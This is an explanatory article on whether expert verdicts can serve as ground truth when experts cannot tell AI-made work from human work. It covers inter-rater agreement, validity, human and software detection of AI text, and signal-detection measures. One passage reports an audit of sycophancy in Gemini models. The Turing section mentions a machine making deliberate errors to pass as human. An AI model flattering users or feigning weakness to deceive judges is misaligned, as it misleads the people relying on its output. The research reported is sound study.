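# Expert judges as ground truth when they cannot tell AI work from human work

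## What does it mean to use expert judgment as ground truth?

Ground truth is the verdict that an evaluation treats as correct and uses to check everything else. In arithmetic, an answer key supplies it. Essays, research papers, paintings and legal memos have no answer key, so institutions rely on experts such as examiners, reviewers, juries and working professionals. Until a few years ago, those experts could usually assume that a person had made the work they were judging. Now it may come from generative AI, which is software that produces text, images and other work on request, and experts often cannot tell by looking whether it did.

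Medical schools in the United States ask applicants for a personal statement, an essay about their motives and experiences. *Death of the Personal Statement* (Vaccaro, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares statements from the 2019 application cycle, before AI chatbots, with new ones that ChatGPT 4.0 wrote from summaries of the originals. Seventeen experienced application readers scored a mixture of the two, without labels, on a seven-point scale. The AI essays averaged 5.02 and the human essays 4.67. The readers guessed authorship correctly 56% of the time, slightly better than chance. It is hard to say what an admissions committee may conclude from these results.

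### Why panels stand in for an answer key

Medical researchers faced the general problem long before AI. To find out how accurate a new diagnostic test is, they must know which patients really have the disease, and for most conditions no single error-free test can tell them. One remedy is panel diagnosis, in which several clinicians review each patient's history, scans and blood results and decide who is ill, and researchers treat their decision as the truth. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, found 81 studies that used such panels, over a third of them on psychiatric disorders. Of the 63 that gave the size of the panel, 47 had two or three members. Only 29 of the 81 reported how the panel handled disagreements, and Bertens and colleagues could find neither theory nor practical guidance on how best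 to run one.

A panel may also share the assumptions behind whatever it is checking. *Reply to Schouten et al*, a 2026 defence of a study on nociplastic pain (pain without clear damage to tissue or nerves), concedes that the study's expert panel and the diagnostic criteria under test drew on the same ideas about the condition, which could inflate the agreement between them.

Grading, peer review, competitions and preference tests all treat expert judgment as ground truth, with no separate list of right answers to check it against. In grading, an examiner's mark is the record of how good an essay is. In peer review, researchers in the same field read a submitted paper and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. In a competition, a jury picks the winner. In preference tests, which AI developers often use, professionals make pairwise comparisons, choosing the better of two pieces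 of work each time. The share of comparisons that one side wins is its win rate.

Because experts are slow and expensive, AI developers often build an automated judge, an AI model meant to score work as the experts would. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one such pipeline. Its builders first test whether experts can apply the editorial standards reliably, then compare the automated judge's labels with labels the experts have agreed on. They aim for an F1 score above 0.70. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. This comparison cannot reveal a mistake that the experts share, and an automated judge that corrected such a mistake would score lower. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), on an AI coach for dental hygiene, acknowledges that an expert has to ground the evaluation, with no guarantee that the expert is right.

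### Judges can agree and be wrong

Psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology and education, distinguishes consistency from correctness. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines reliability as the extent to which scores stay consistent over replications of a measurement procedure, for instance when another examiner marks the same script. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people use it to measure. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test, so the same mark can support one conclusion but not another.

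Expert judgment can differ from what it is meant to measure. In an invented example, four students each submit an essay, and two examiners mark each essay out of ten. The marks should reflect how well each student understands the subject. An oral examination, also marked out of ten, measures this separately.

| Student | Examiner 1 | Examiner 2 | Oral examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 5 |
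| B | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The examiners never differ by more than a point, and their marks correlate at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. But their average mark has a correlation of exactly zero with the oral result. Let us say both examiners were rewarding fluent prose.

More examiners would barely help. We can write each mark as X = T + B + e, where T is the student's understanding, B is the effect of fluent prose, which every examiner likes equally, and e is the individual examiner's whim. If these are unrelated to one another and have variances of 1, 3 and 1, the marks of any two examiners correlate at (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8. Averaging over n examiners divides the variance of e by n but leaves B unchanged, so the average correlates with understanding at 1/√(4 + 1/n), which never exceeds 0.5. Going from one examiner to ten raises this correlation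 only from 0.45 to 0.49, while the reliability of the average rises from 0.8 to 0.98.

Lee and Harris point out that bias can lower validity without affecting reliability. If the bias varies between test-takers, a reliability coefficient that includes it will even rise, because the bias then counts as part of the "true score". Despite its name, a true score in classical test theory is only the average that repeated measurements would give, whatever they actually measure.

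### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often two judges of the same work reach the same verdict. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing standards that the American Educational Research Association publishes with other bodies, counts variation between qualified raters as measurement error. The percentage of agreement can make judges look more reliable than they are, because two reviewers who reject nearly every paper will agree most of the time even if they read none of them.

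Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of works on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates but independently of the other. Suppose two reviewers read 100 papers. Both accept 4 and both reject 82; the first alone accepts 6 more, and the second alone accepts 8 more. They agree on 86 papers, so p_o = 0.86. The first accepts 10% of papers and the second 12%, so p_e = 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804. Kappa is therefore 0.056/0.196, or about 0.29, which means that the reviewers reached less than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance, despite agreeing on 86% of papers.

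A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative kappa means it is worse. Kappa also depends on how many categories the judges have and how evenly they use them, so no single cut-off for "good" agreement works for every study.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead, which roughly compares the differences between works with the differences between judges. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-written research plans for a lung-cancer task, and the intraclass correlation for overall quality was negative, a sign that the experts did not agree reliably. The difference between AI agents with and without added skills was smaller than the average gap between two experts rating the same output. The experts may have lacked training or a good rating form, and the plans may have been too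 alike for anyone to rank consistently, so the result need not mean the experts were careless.

Consensus can hide this kind of disagreement. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, used human ratings as reference labels because qualities such as sycophancy lack objective definitions. Its automated judge matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.78, but agreement among the human raters was much lower, so the 0.78 alone makes the ground truth look more reliable than it was. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to explain how they validated their ground truth, including inter-rater agreement. This check is useful because judges who cannot agree are unreliable for any purpose, but the four essays above would have passed it easily.

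### The work and its maker

The validity of an expert verdict depends on the conclusion drawn from it, and people commonly draw two conclusions from the same verdict. One is a claim about the work, for example that a paper is sound. The other is a claim about the maker, meaning whoever submitted the work, for example that a student understands the subject. Messick (1994), in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, observed that experts sometimes assess a performance in its own right but more often as a "vehicle" for assessing knowledge or skill. A driving examiner, for example, watches one short drive to judge whether the person can drive.

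We can judge a person by the score their submitted work receives only if they made the work themselves and making work of that kind requires the quality we are judging them on. Ghostwriters and helpful parents always broke the first condition now and then, but it held often enough that institutions seldom wrote it down, and they came to use one judgment for both the work and its maker. An examiner's mark described the essay and also went on the student's record, and an accepted paper added to the literature and also helped its authors get hired. A prize honoured a picture and established the painter's reputation.

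The unwritten condition can matter a great deal. Residency programmes, which train new doctors in a specialty, also ask for personal statements. According to *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements* (Menon, Solomon and colleagues, 2025), programmes use these statements in deciding whom to interview and in the final ranking of candidates, and have put more weight on such material since USMLE Step 1, a medical licensing examination, went pass/fail.

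The medical-school study separates claims about the essays from claims about the applicants unusually well. ChatGPT worked from summaries of the human essays, so both sets represented the same applicants, and the extra 0.35 points for the AI versions can hardly mean better applicants. The result supports the claim that experienced readers scored the AI essays somewhat higher, but not that the applicants are more promising. The score alone doesn't distinguish a better essay from a better applicant.

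Developers often run preference tests to learn whether a model can do professional work. A win rate is evidence about this only if the model made the documents attributed to it and people made the others.

### Turing's question was a different one

Judges who cannot tell a machine's work from a person's will remind many readers of the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, then must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questions.

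The judge in the imitation game decides whether a respondent is a human or a machine, while a quality panel decides how good the work is. These judgments can conflict. Turing foresaw that an interrogator might unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. A quality panel would mark it down for those mistakes. An AI essay may be impossible to tell from a human one when both are clumsy, and easy to tell apart when both are excellent. Judges who cannot identify AI work may also still score it differently from human work, as the admissions readers did.

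Turing's interrogator could also ask questions, whereas a panel usually receives a finished object. He pointed out that examiners already played a version of his game, with one player left out, in the viva voce, an oral exam used to find out whether somebody understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Examiners in a viva are assessing the maker, and they rely on the two sides being able to respond to each other.

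### Three positions on what the verdict is worth

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much not knowing a work's origin undermines an expert's verdict on it. Three positions recur, and the same person may well hold one about proofs and another about memoirs.

One view is that origin is irrelevant if the work is good. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviews 30 studies in which people mostly guessed the origin of AI content at around chance, and argues that scrutiny of a paper's methods and results does not depend on how the text was produced. This argument is most convincing where the reader can check everything on the page, as with a mathematical proof. It is less convincing where experts take a good deal on trust. A reviewer who has not rerun an experiment, for example, is assuming that somebody ran it.

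Others object that the verdict presupposes a human maker. Turing quoted an early version of this objection from a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not grant that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, in its extreme form, this view leaves each of us sure of no mind but our own, and he thought most of its supporters would abandon it if a machine could defend its sonnet in an oral examination. But the objection doesn't require a theory of machine feeling. A personal statement reports that somebody did certain things and cared about them. If nobody did, the statement is false however well it reads, and a reader who scored it as testimony gave credit for things that never happened. The dispute is then over which standards of merit implicitly include facts about the maker, such as experience,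 effort or sincerity. Such facts surely matter in judging a memoir and surely don't in judging a proof, but it is harder to say whether they matter in judging a painting.

The remaining position is that the experts' verdict was always partly a response to polish. Ramos notes that long before generative AI, applicants who could pay for editing or a statement-writing service benefited from readers' taste for refined prose. Messick called this fault construct-irrelevant variance, meaning variation in scores that comes from something other than the quality being assessed. On this view, AI has only made the polish that readers already rewarded easier to get. This fits another result from Vaccaro and colleagues, whose readers were more likely to think an essay was written by a human if they had scored it highly.

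However, polish is sometimes relevant to what a test is meant to measure. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematics, for example, may not belong in a test of mathematical knowledge but may belong in a test of broader mathematical ability. Examiners who rewarded good prose were using a sensible proxy for good thinking if people who wrote well also tended to think well, though AI has since made that proxy unreliable. Otherwise, the examiners were already misjudging the human essays.

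## Can experts tell AI work from human work?

If experts could recognise AI work by reading it, institutions could set that work aside and keep trusting experts' judgments of the rest. Researchers measure this ability as attribution accuracy, the share of works a judge correctly identifies as human or AI. Random guessing averages 50% when half the works are AI-made. Recent studies report figures from 28% to 100%.

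### Thirty studies, mostly near chance

Ramos collected these figures by searching Scopus, an index of academic publications, for studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people had to say whether something came from AI. The search returned 22,541 records. Ramos screened the first 1,200 in order of relevance and stopped because the last 100 had produced nothing eligible. Ramos then read 44 papers in full and kept 30, which together tested 3,537 people. The studies differed too much in task and design to pool their results, so the review only describes them.

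In 17 of the 30 studies, the researchers said they could not be confident that people beat chance. In six they said that people did, and in seven they took no clear position. Because four studies tested people in two settings, the review has 34 accuracy estimates. Ramos calculated a 95% confidence interval for each, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the data. The interval lay wholly above 50% for all three estimates on voices, three of the seven on images, and two of the 24 on text. Those two text estimates came from stories in Hungarian and chat conversations, which are not the kinds of text that institutions use to judge competence. For personal statements, manuscripts and academic essays, accuracy averaged 58%, weighted by the number of raters.

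Ramos concludes that people generally do not tell AI content from human content reliably better than chance. That may be true of the general public, but the review's statistics can't establish it for experts.

### Raters and judgments

The intervals treat the number of raters as the sample size and ignore how many judgments each rater made. In one of the studies, 21 security professionals sorted phishing material and got 145 answers right, or 57%, which implies about 254 answers in total. A sample size of 21 gives an interval of 36% to 75%, which is consistent with guessing, while a sample size of 254 gives 51% to 63%, which excludes chance.

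An interval of this type (a Wilson interval) lies entirely above 50% only if the observed accuracy exceeds 0.5 + 0.98/√n, where n is the sample size. The threshold is 71% for 21 raters and 85% for eight. For two or three raters it is above 100%, so even a perfect score would not count as better than chance. Twelve of the 30 studies had 21 raters or fewer, and nearly all of those used professionals, so the review was least able to detect skill among experts.

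Counting every judgment as independent makes the opposite mistake and overstates the evidence, because one perceptive reader can supply many correct answers and many readers can spot the same clumsy text. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) shows both problems. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot available, some after being warned that a detector would scan their work. Then 251 judges, who did not know that every writer had access to AI, compared pairs of pieces and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. If the judgments were independent, guessing would produce a result this far from 50% about once in 4,000 experiments. If we used the number of judges as the sample size instead, the result would have to reach 56% to be distinguishable from guessing, and it would fall short. But the comparisons involved only 41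 pieces of writing, so a few unusual ones could have produced the whole effect.

A better analysis would allow for differences between raters and between texts, but it requires each rater's individual answers, and most of the studies in the review reported only a total. Failing to beat chance also doesn't prove that people were guessing. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference from chance is too small to matter.

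The 58% average covers 178 raters, including 63 lecturers who read excerpts resembling German theses and 60 trainee teachers, so surgeons and admissions readers hardly affect it. The lowest figure, 28%, is how often language instructors recognised machine translations as machine work. Anyone inclined to answer "human" will do badly on the machine half of the test and well on the human half, so this figure is not comparable with the rest.

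### Experts who failed and experts who didn't

Twenty experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons judged whether full-length research manuscripts of about 2,500 words were written by surgeons or by ChatGPT-4. According to Ramos, they were right 54% of the time. The length of the manuscripts and the surgeons' knowledge of the specialty helped little. The medical-school application readers did about as badly with personal statements, judging 56% correctly.

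Goodman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Machine?*, used a very similar task and got the opposite result. Two raters sorted 100 statements, 50 written by applicants to a physical therapy programme in the 2021–2022 cycle and 50 by Google's Gemini. The raters were right 97% and 99% of the time. Their kappa of 0.92 implies that they disagreed on about four statements, so the three errors by one rater and the single error by the other seem to have been on different statements.

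Two hundred judgments at this level of accuracy can't be luck, so at least one rater could tell these statements apart. But two raters are too few to show how common the ability is among admissions staff. The AI texts may also have been easier to identify than those in the medical-school study, where ChatGPT wrote from summaries of a person's particular experiences, which makes AI text harder to spot.

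The 100% at the top of the range deserves much less weight. Holyoak (2026), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, compared one poem by a poet with one by a language model responding to the same prompt. Two expert poets each identified the AI poem, but if both had guessed, there would have been a one-in-four chance that both were right.

### The same proposals, read by physicists and by AI

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) directly compares judges, using one-page plans for eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a plan, and so did mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, for a total of 32 proposals, 24 of them by AI. All followed the same template, and the researchers had an AI model correct typing and grammar mistakes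 in the human ones so that errors wouldn't reveal which proposals were human.

Four of the paper's authors, all faculty members or senior postdocs, and several AI models then read all 32 proposals without labels. Nobody told the readers how many proposals of each kind there were.

| Reader | AI-written proposals recognised | Human-written proposals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists, on average | 79% | 72% |
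| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 100% | 100% |

The physicists' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. They tended to suspect AI when a plan looked "too clean", had no citations or gave its timeline in round numbers, and to infer a human author from insider jargon or a narrow, feasible scope. They applied these cues inconsistently, and sometimes a feature that suggested a human author to one reviewer suggested AI to another. One reviewer guessed "AI" for a proposal because they had "already selected two humans". The two leading AI reviewers cited similar features and made no errors.

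We should be as cautious about that perfect score as Liu and colleagues are, because there were only eight human proposals. A reader with a 25% chance of mistaking each human proposal for AI work would still get all eight right about 10% of the time.

The physicists' results are also less useful than they look. Their overall accuracy was 77%, but each of them could have scored 75% by answering "AI" every time. Their "AI" answers were right 89% of the time, and their "human" answers only 53%. Both figures depend on the share of proposals that came from AI. If the same reviewers read 1,000 proposals, 100 of them from AI, and made errors at the same rates, they would correctly identify 79 AI proposals and mislabel 252 human ones as AI. About three in four of their "AI" answers would then be wrong.

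One physicist was right about 59% of these proposals, while Claude Opus 4.8 was right about all of them. Calling a text undetectable makes little sense without saying who is trying to detect it, how long they have and what tools they may use. When a study reports that experts couldn't tell, the result applies to those experts and those texts. An applicant, editor or journalist with a better reader may still be able to tell, perhaps years later.

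### What makes a good judge

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (January 2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles, label each as human or AI, and write a paragraph explaining why. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Five annotators often used such models for writing but had no special training, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article. They relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features that are hard to assess with automatic detectors.

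Voting doesn't explain this, because if five independent readers are each right 59% of the time, their majority is right only about 67% of the time. That 59% is the average accuracy in Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, where 214 people judged 500 texts in ten genres, half of them by AI. With 7,943 usable judgments, the result is comfortably above chance but far below that of the frequent users. Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human", and did better on factual and structured formats than on more complex genres.

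Practice with AI writing therefore seems to matter a lot, although people who choose to use these models every day may differ from others in ways that also help. Judging more texts barely helped in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues, where the learning effect was 0.1 to 0.2%. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which short training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a model from 2020, only to about 55%.

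Feedback can at least correct people's false beliefs about AI prose. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tended to assume that AI prose would be highly cohesive and static, with many nouns and few verbs. Those told after each answer whether they were right stopped treating these features as decisive.

Knowing the subject is less clearly useful. Doru (2025) reports that experts' accuracy did not appear to depend on how familiar they were with a text's content, because they judged mainly by style and coherence. This fits the surgeons' poor result. But *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.35 between self-reported domain expertise and accuracy among 1,054 people judging news articles, even though the group as a whole could not tell human from machine. That correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation between people.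 The paper also reports that accuracy fell after about 30 articles in a row, which is fewer than many examiners mark in a day. However, participants averaged just over two judgments each, so few people can have judged that many.

Accuracy also depends on whether people have been warned that AI might be involved. In one of the studies that Ramos reviewed, people chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. Those who had heard beforehand that it might be an AI were right 85% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 52% of the time. The study had only 21 participants, but people in any experiment that asks "human or AI?" have likewise been warned. Examiners working through a pile of essays have other things to think about, and will probably notice less than they would in an experiment.

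Longer texts give a judge more evidence. Chicago Booth, the business school, reports that three commercial detectors performed reasonably well on medium and long passages but lost accuracy below 50 words. But the surgeons' 2,500-word manuscripts suggest that length helps little if a judge doesn't know what to look for.

The signs of AI writing also change with each model. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, describes an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite of articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 matched topics. Graphite measures how differently two collections of text use words, with zero meaning no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 against human writing, down from 0.064 for Opus 5. OpenAI's models moved the other way. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra further from human writing than its predecessor, so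 newer models are not always harder to spot. A reader who had learned to look for dashes would have lost that clue in one release, but 2,548 other words, phrases and sentence patterns still appeared at least twice as often in Opus 5.5's articles as in human ones. The near-perfect result of Russell and colleagues was for models from early 2025. It shows how good people can get at recognising models they know well, but they may need to keep learning new signs as models change.

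### How detectors work

An AI detector is software that reads a text and returns a verdict on its origin, usually with a score. One approach measures how predictable the words are. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the detector combines the probabilities of all N words into a number called perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Some AI detectors measure perplexity, which is higher when a text's words are less probable. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If the third word had a probability of 0.01, perplexity would rise to 7.5. Language models tend to produce probable words, so low perplexity suggests AI. These detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across a text. Burstiness tends to be higher in human writing.

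Another approach is to train a program to tell AI text from human text, using many examples of known origin. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram's makers say they also look for human texts that the program tends to mistake for AI and retrain it on those, a method called hard-negative mining.

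Since this year, a simpler option has been to ask a leading general-purpose model. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave such models one document at a time, with a plain prompt and no tools. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Unlike most detectors, these models also quote the passages that led to their verdict, so a person can check their reasons. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer co-wrote the paper, as did a researcher at Pangram.

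### How often detectors err

A detector can label a human text as AI (a false positive) or an AI text as human (a false negative). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A program that always answered "human" would have no false positives but would miss every AI text. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were by well-known writers and scientists and predated ChatGPT. The AI passages were divided into an ordinary set and a harder set. Desai and colleagues ran larger tests on newer systems and counted false positives on 9,687 English texts.

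| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged as AI | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0% ordinary, 10% harder |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% ordinary, 11% harder |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | under 1% ordinary, 18% harder |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | about 3% |

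In the harder set of the Epoch AI test, all three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the AI-written scientific passages, compared with 1% to 5% of the fiction. But 16 of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged as AI were fiction. *SnapJudge* (2026), a more specialised tool built for mathematical papers, flagged none of its makers' human test passages and caught 90 to 100% of peer reviews written by language models.

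General-purpose models also ranked highest in a detector benchmark published on 30 September 2026. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* gives results for 494 private writing samples, half of them human documents and half AI rewrites. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two halves, at 98.38% (eight mistakes). GPT-6 Astra was second at 95.75% (21 mistakes). These figures don't show how many human documents were mislabelled as AI, which would matter more to a school than the average.

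Good detectors now beat nearly all the human judges in this section at telling entirely human prose from entirely AI prose. They also beat people in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues, where two tools scored 88% on the same texts on which people scored 59%. These results seem to conflict with the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors*, in which the computer scientist Patrick Traynor and colleagues call detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". But a tool can do well on a benchmark and still be a bad basis for punishing someone, and there are several reasons for caution.

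Much writing is part human and part AI. When a person had the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy fell to 81%. Such texts are hard to classify partly because benchmarks and detectors define AI writing differently. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including some in which the model changed about 2% of the words. Pangram requires more editing than that before it labels a text AI-assisted, and the public version of SnapJudge classes AI-polished writing with human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both produced few false positives when only "AI" verdicts counted. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts also counted and lower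 confidence was accepted.

Detectors can also give contradictory results for the same text. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes being accused by a reader of using AI. Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as 100% AI with high confidence. It then labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human with high confidence. At least one of those results was wrong, though one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Detector scores have already contributed to disputes over literary prizes.

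Average error rates may also hide much higher ones for particular groups. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. As *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts, one detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI, while the detectors rarely misjudged native speakers. Perplexity may explain the difference, because people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their words easier to predict. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that subject matter and the conventions of a discipline could also raise these writers' detector scores, and therefore compares original and edited versions of the same writing. Anecdotal evidence suggests a similar problem for autistic writers, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as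 AI-Generated* (2026).

The 2023 result is probably out of date for the best detectors. The detection company Turnitin responded that the gap between native and non-native writers appeared only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Pangram reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays, including those by English learners. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, finds that suspicious because perfect scores often mean that something is wrong with the test, such as the detector having been trained on the test essays. She also objects that Pangram's case studies report either false positives or false negatives, when readers need both. Her suspicion doesn't prove the result false, and the independent tests also found very few false positives. But well-known authors don't represent English learners well, and much of the reassuring evidence about learners still comes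 from companies that sell detectors.

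## If judges cannot name the origin, can their scores still differ?

They can. The medical-school admissions readers identified the author correctly only 56% of the time, yet they scored the AI statements 0.35 points higher on average. To give a statement a high mark, a reader only has to like something in it, perhaps its smooth transitions. To identify the author, the reader must also know whether smooth transitions are more typical of AI or of people. Readers who don't know, or who are wrong about it, can keep giving AI statements higher marks without recognising them as AI-written.

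Discriminability is how much AI and human works differ in what a judge perceives. It can be high even when judges name the origin no more accurately than chance.

### Sensitivity and bias

Attribution accuracy mixes how well a judge separates AI work from human work with how readily the judge answers "human". Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Let H be the share of human works that the judge calls human, and F the share of AI works that the judge calls human. Then

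d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when the judge calls the same share of AI works and human works "human". With equal numbers of AI and human works and no bias, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% accuracy. The criterion, c, measures bias, and a negative value means the judge leans towards "human".

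In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) applied these measures to an online test in which 11,123 blog readers judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or by AI. Most of them also named a favourite. The table compares how people judged their own favourite with how everyone else judged the same pictures. The last three columns are calculated from the first two, and the accuracy assumes equal numbers of AI and human pictures.

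| Judges | Human pictures called human | AI pictures called human | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging their favourite | 87% | 68% | 0.66 | −0.80 | 59.5% |
| Everyone else | 65% | 46% | 0.49 | −0.14 | 59.5% |

The two groups had the same accuracy, but people were far more willing to call a picture human if it was their favourite, whether a person or AI had made it.

A strong bias towards one answer can also hide a judge's sensitivity to the difference between AI and human work. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four commercial language models judged short German chat messages, some written by students and some by AI. Every model recognised at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, including the two models that had written them. The models also rated their confidence. Depending on the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 69% to 90%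 chance of giving a random AI message a more AI-leaning rating than a random human message, so it had picked up a difference that its answers barely reflected.

Human judges miss available information too. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish a failure of encoding, where the texts contain no information about their source, from a failure of readout, where the judge doesn't extract information that is there. They showed 1,920 members of the public a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-5. Each participant made one choice. Half had to pick the AI answer and half the human one, which is logically the same task. Sensitivity was 0.77 for those looking for the AI and 0.27 for those looking for the human. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the two sources 92.5%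 of the time, so the failure was mostly one of readout. Participants still gave weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones but didn't help with GPT-5's.

Every answer in that experiment had earned full marks under the scoring rules of the test it came from, so the scores did not differ even though the texts were easy to tell apart by origin. Scores can also differ without revealing a text's origin.

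### How overlap limits accuracy and score gaps

Suppose 100 human essays and 100 AI essays get these scores on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Score | Human essays | AI essays | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | Human | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | Either | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | AI | 40 |

Someone who knew this table but saw only an essay's score could guess its source most accurately by naming the source whose essays get that score more often. This would be right for 120 of the 200 essays, or 60%.

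Total variation distance, or TV, measures how little two distributions overlap. To calculate it, take the difference between the human and AI shares at each score, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

Here P_H(x) and P_A(x) are the shares of human and AI works with score x. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no score in common. In the table, TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

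The best possible accuracy follows directly. With equal numbers of AI and human works, the best guesser is right in ½ Σ max(P_H, P_A) of cases. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them, and each distribution adds up to 1, so

best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

For the table this is ½ + 0.1, or 60%. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives the same result for whole texts, expressed as the smallest possible error, ½(1 − TV), and notes that a better detector can get closer to this limit but can't beat it. Reducing a text to a score can lose information about its source but can't create any, so the texts must differ at least as much as their scores do.

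TV also limits how far apart the average scores can be. To turn the human column of the table into the AI column, we would have to change 20 of the 100 scores, from 1 to 3. In general we have to change a share TV of the scores, and no score can change by more than R, the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. Therefore

gap in mean score ≤ R × TV

The means in the table are 1.8 and 2.2, so the gap is 0.4, which equals 2 × 0.2. The gap would be smaller if the changed scores moved only part of the way along the scale.

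### What a preference reveals

A gap in scores also implies a minimum level of discriminability. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reviewers scored AI research ideas 1.25 points higher than human ones for excitement. The scale runs from 1 to 10, so R is 9. If that gap is real, TV is at least 1.25/9, or 0.14, and the best accuracy is at least 57%. A judge who knew how scores were distributed for each source could name the origin at least that often from the scores alone.

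The true figure is probably higher, because 57% assumes that scores differ by the full nine points whenever they differ at all. If the scores instead followed two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 1.25-point gap between their means would give a d′ of 0.83 and a best accuracy of about 66%.

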